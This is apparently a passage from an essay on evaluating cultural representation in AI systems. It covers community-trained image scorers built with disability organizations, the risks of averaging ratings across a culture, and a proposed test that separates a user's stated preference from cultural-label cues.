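Developers can instead train a judge on ratings from the people concerned. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) did this with three disability organizations: one for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, and two for people of short stature, in Kenya and the United States. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be portrayed. The Kenyan blindness organization wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, partly to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

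One designated leader from each organization rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, usually about 300 of them. The researchers trained a separate scoring model on each leader's ratings and tested it on new images. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is:

τ = share of image pairs that both rank in the same order − share that they rank in opposite orders

The scorers reached a τ of 0.22 for the Kenyan blindness organization, 0.35 for the Kenyan short-stature organization and 0.50 for the American one. A τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the leader ordered about three-quarters of the pairs the same way. CLIPScore, the common measure of how well a picture matches its text, reached only 0.02 to 0.13. The best existing measure, LLaVAScore, came closer to the community scorers, and their advantage over it wasn't statistically clear.

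The researchers also used the scorers as filters. An untrained version of the same model let through 95 to 100 percent of the images the leaders had rated badly. The trained versions let through 20 to 50 percent, while keeping 69 to 90 percent of the good ones. Such filters could suit a product that generates several pictures and shows only the best, although many bad ones would still get through.

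The same leaders supplied the ratings for training and testing, so the results show that a scorer can partly predict one person's judgement. The researchers deliberately chose a single rater because each leader had spent time building agreement within the organization, which gave them authority to speak for it. This is reasonable for an organization that has discussed what it wants and can replace its leader. It is harder to justify for "Indians" or "Muslims", who have no such organization and disagree about much more.

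Averaging ratings from many members of a culture can hide a minority's objections. Suppose five Indians rate a wedding picture 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The average of 3.4 suggests a fairly good picture, but the two low ratings may come from Dalits who find it demeaning. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the related risk that a model may seem culturally fluent only because it meets the dominant culture's expectations.

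Developers should keep the individual ratings and check whether the low ones come from a particular part of the community. They could also give more weight to objections from people whom a picture or text might stigmatize than to the majority's approval, since a demeaning picture mainly harms those people. Objections that a picture is merely dull or old-fashioned don't need this extra weight.

The problem is smaller in a private conversation, because Ngozi can speak for herself. Representatives matter most for what a system produces before she has said anything, and for text and images about other people.

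### A test that separates the person from the label

A test can show whether a system responds to the person or to their cultural label by varying the two independently. Suppose relatives in the user's culture usually decide together about an operation. Half of the simulated users first say that they want to decide with their family, and the other half say that they want to decide alone. All of them then ask how to prepare for an operation.

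The conversation also contains a correct cue to the user's culture, a wrong cue that points to a culture where patients usually decide alone, or no cue. This gives six combinations:

| Cue | User follows the norm | User doesn't follow the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Involving the family is right, but the system may have relied on the label alone | Involving the family shows that the label outweighed the user's words |
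| Wrong | Leaving the family out suggests that a mistaken label outweighed the user's words | Leaving the family out is right, but the wrong label would also have led there |
| None | Leaving the family out suggests that the default culture outweighed the user's words | Leaving the family out is right, but the default answer would probably have done so anyway |

CCBench removed explicit statements of identity from the conversations but left subtler cues such as greetings, so it covers part of the table's bottom row. The table shows why its high avoid rates prove little. A test that includes only users who fit their culture has the opposite weakness, because a system that stereotypes everyone would pass.

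Two differences summarize the results:

Response to the person = share of answers that involve the family for users who follow the norm − share for users who don't, with the same cue

Response to the label = share with the correct cue − share with no cue, for the same kind of user

Suppose a system given the correct cue involves the family in 90 percent of answers to users who want this and 60 percent of answers to users who don't. Without a cue, it does so in 50 and 10 percent, respectively. With the correct cue, the response to the person is 30 points (90 minus 60). For users who want to decide alone, the response to the label is 50 points (60 minus 10), so the label changes the answer more than their own words do. Ideally, the response to the person would be close to 100 points with every cue, and the response to the label would be close to zero.

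Developers should also run the test without the user's statement. The two kinds of user then look the same, so the system should ask or offer both options. Dev and colleagues also want systems to acknowledge ambiguity when cues are missing. But in their example about disagreeing with a boss, the system asks for context and then recommends directness to a Dutch user and indirectness to a Japanese one. That advice would suit only users who follow their culture's norm.

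The test needs several kinds of cue, because Weeber and colleagues found that names and explicit statements can lead to different conclusions. It also needs a placebo cue, such as a favourite planet, and cases that involve norms from the default culture, such as an English user who doesn't want a roast on Sunday. For image generators, developers should score the revised prompt as well as the picture, because the audit of prompt revision traced some clichés to that step.

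Tests need a different standard for some cultural norms. If a culture plays down depression, a system should earn a point for describing the symptoms accurately and suggesting help that the user would accept. It shouldn't earn one for playing down depression too, even when the user follows the norm.
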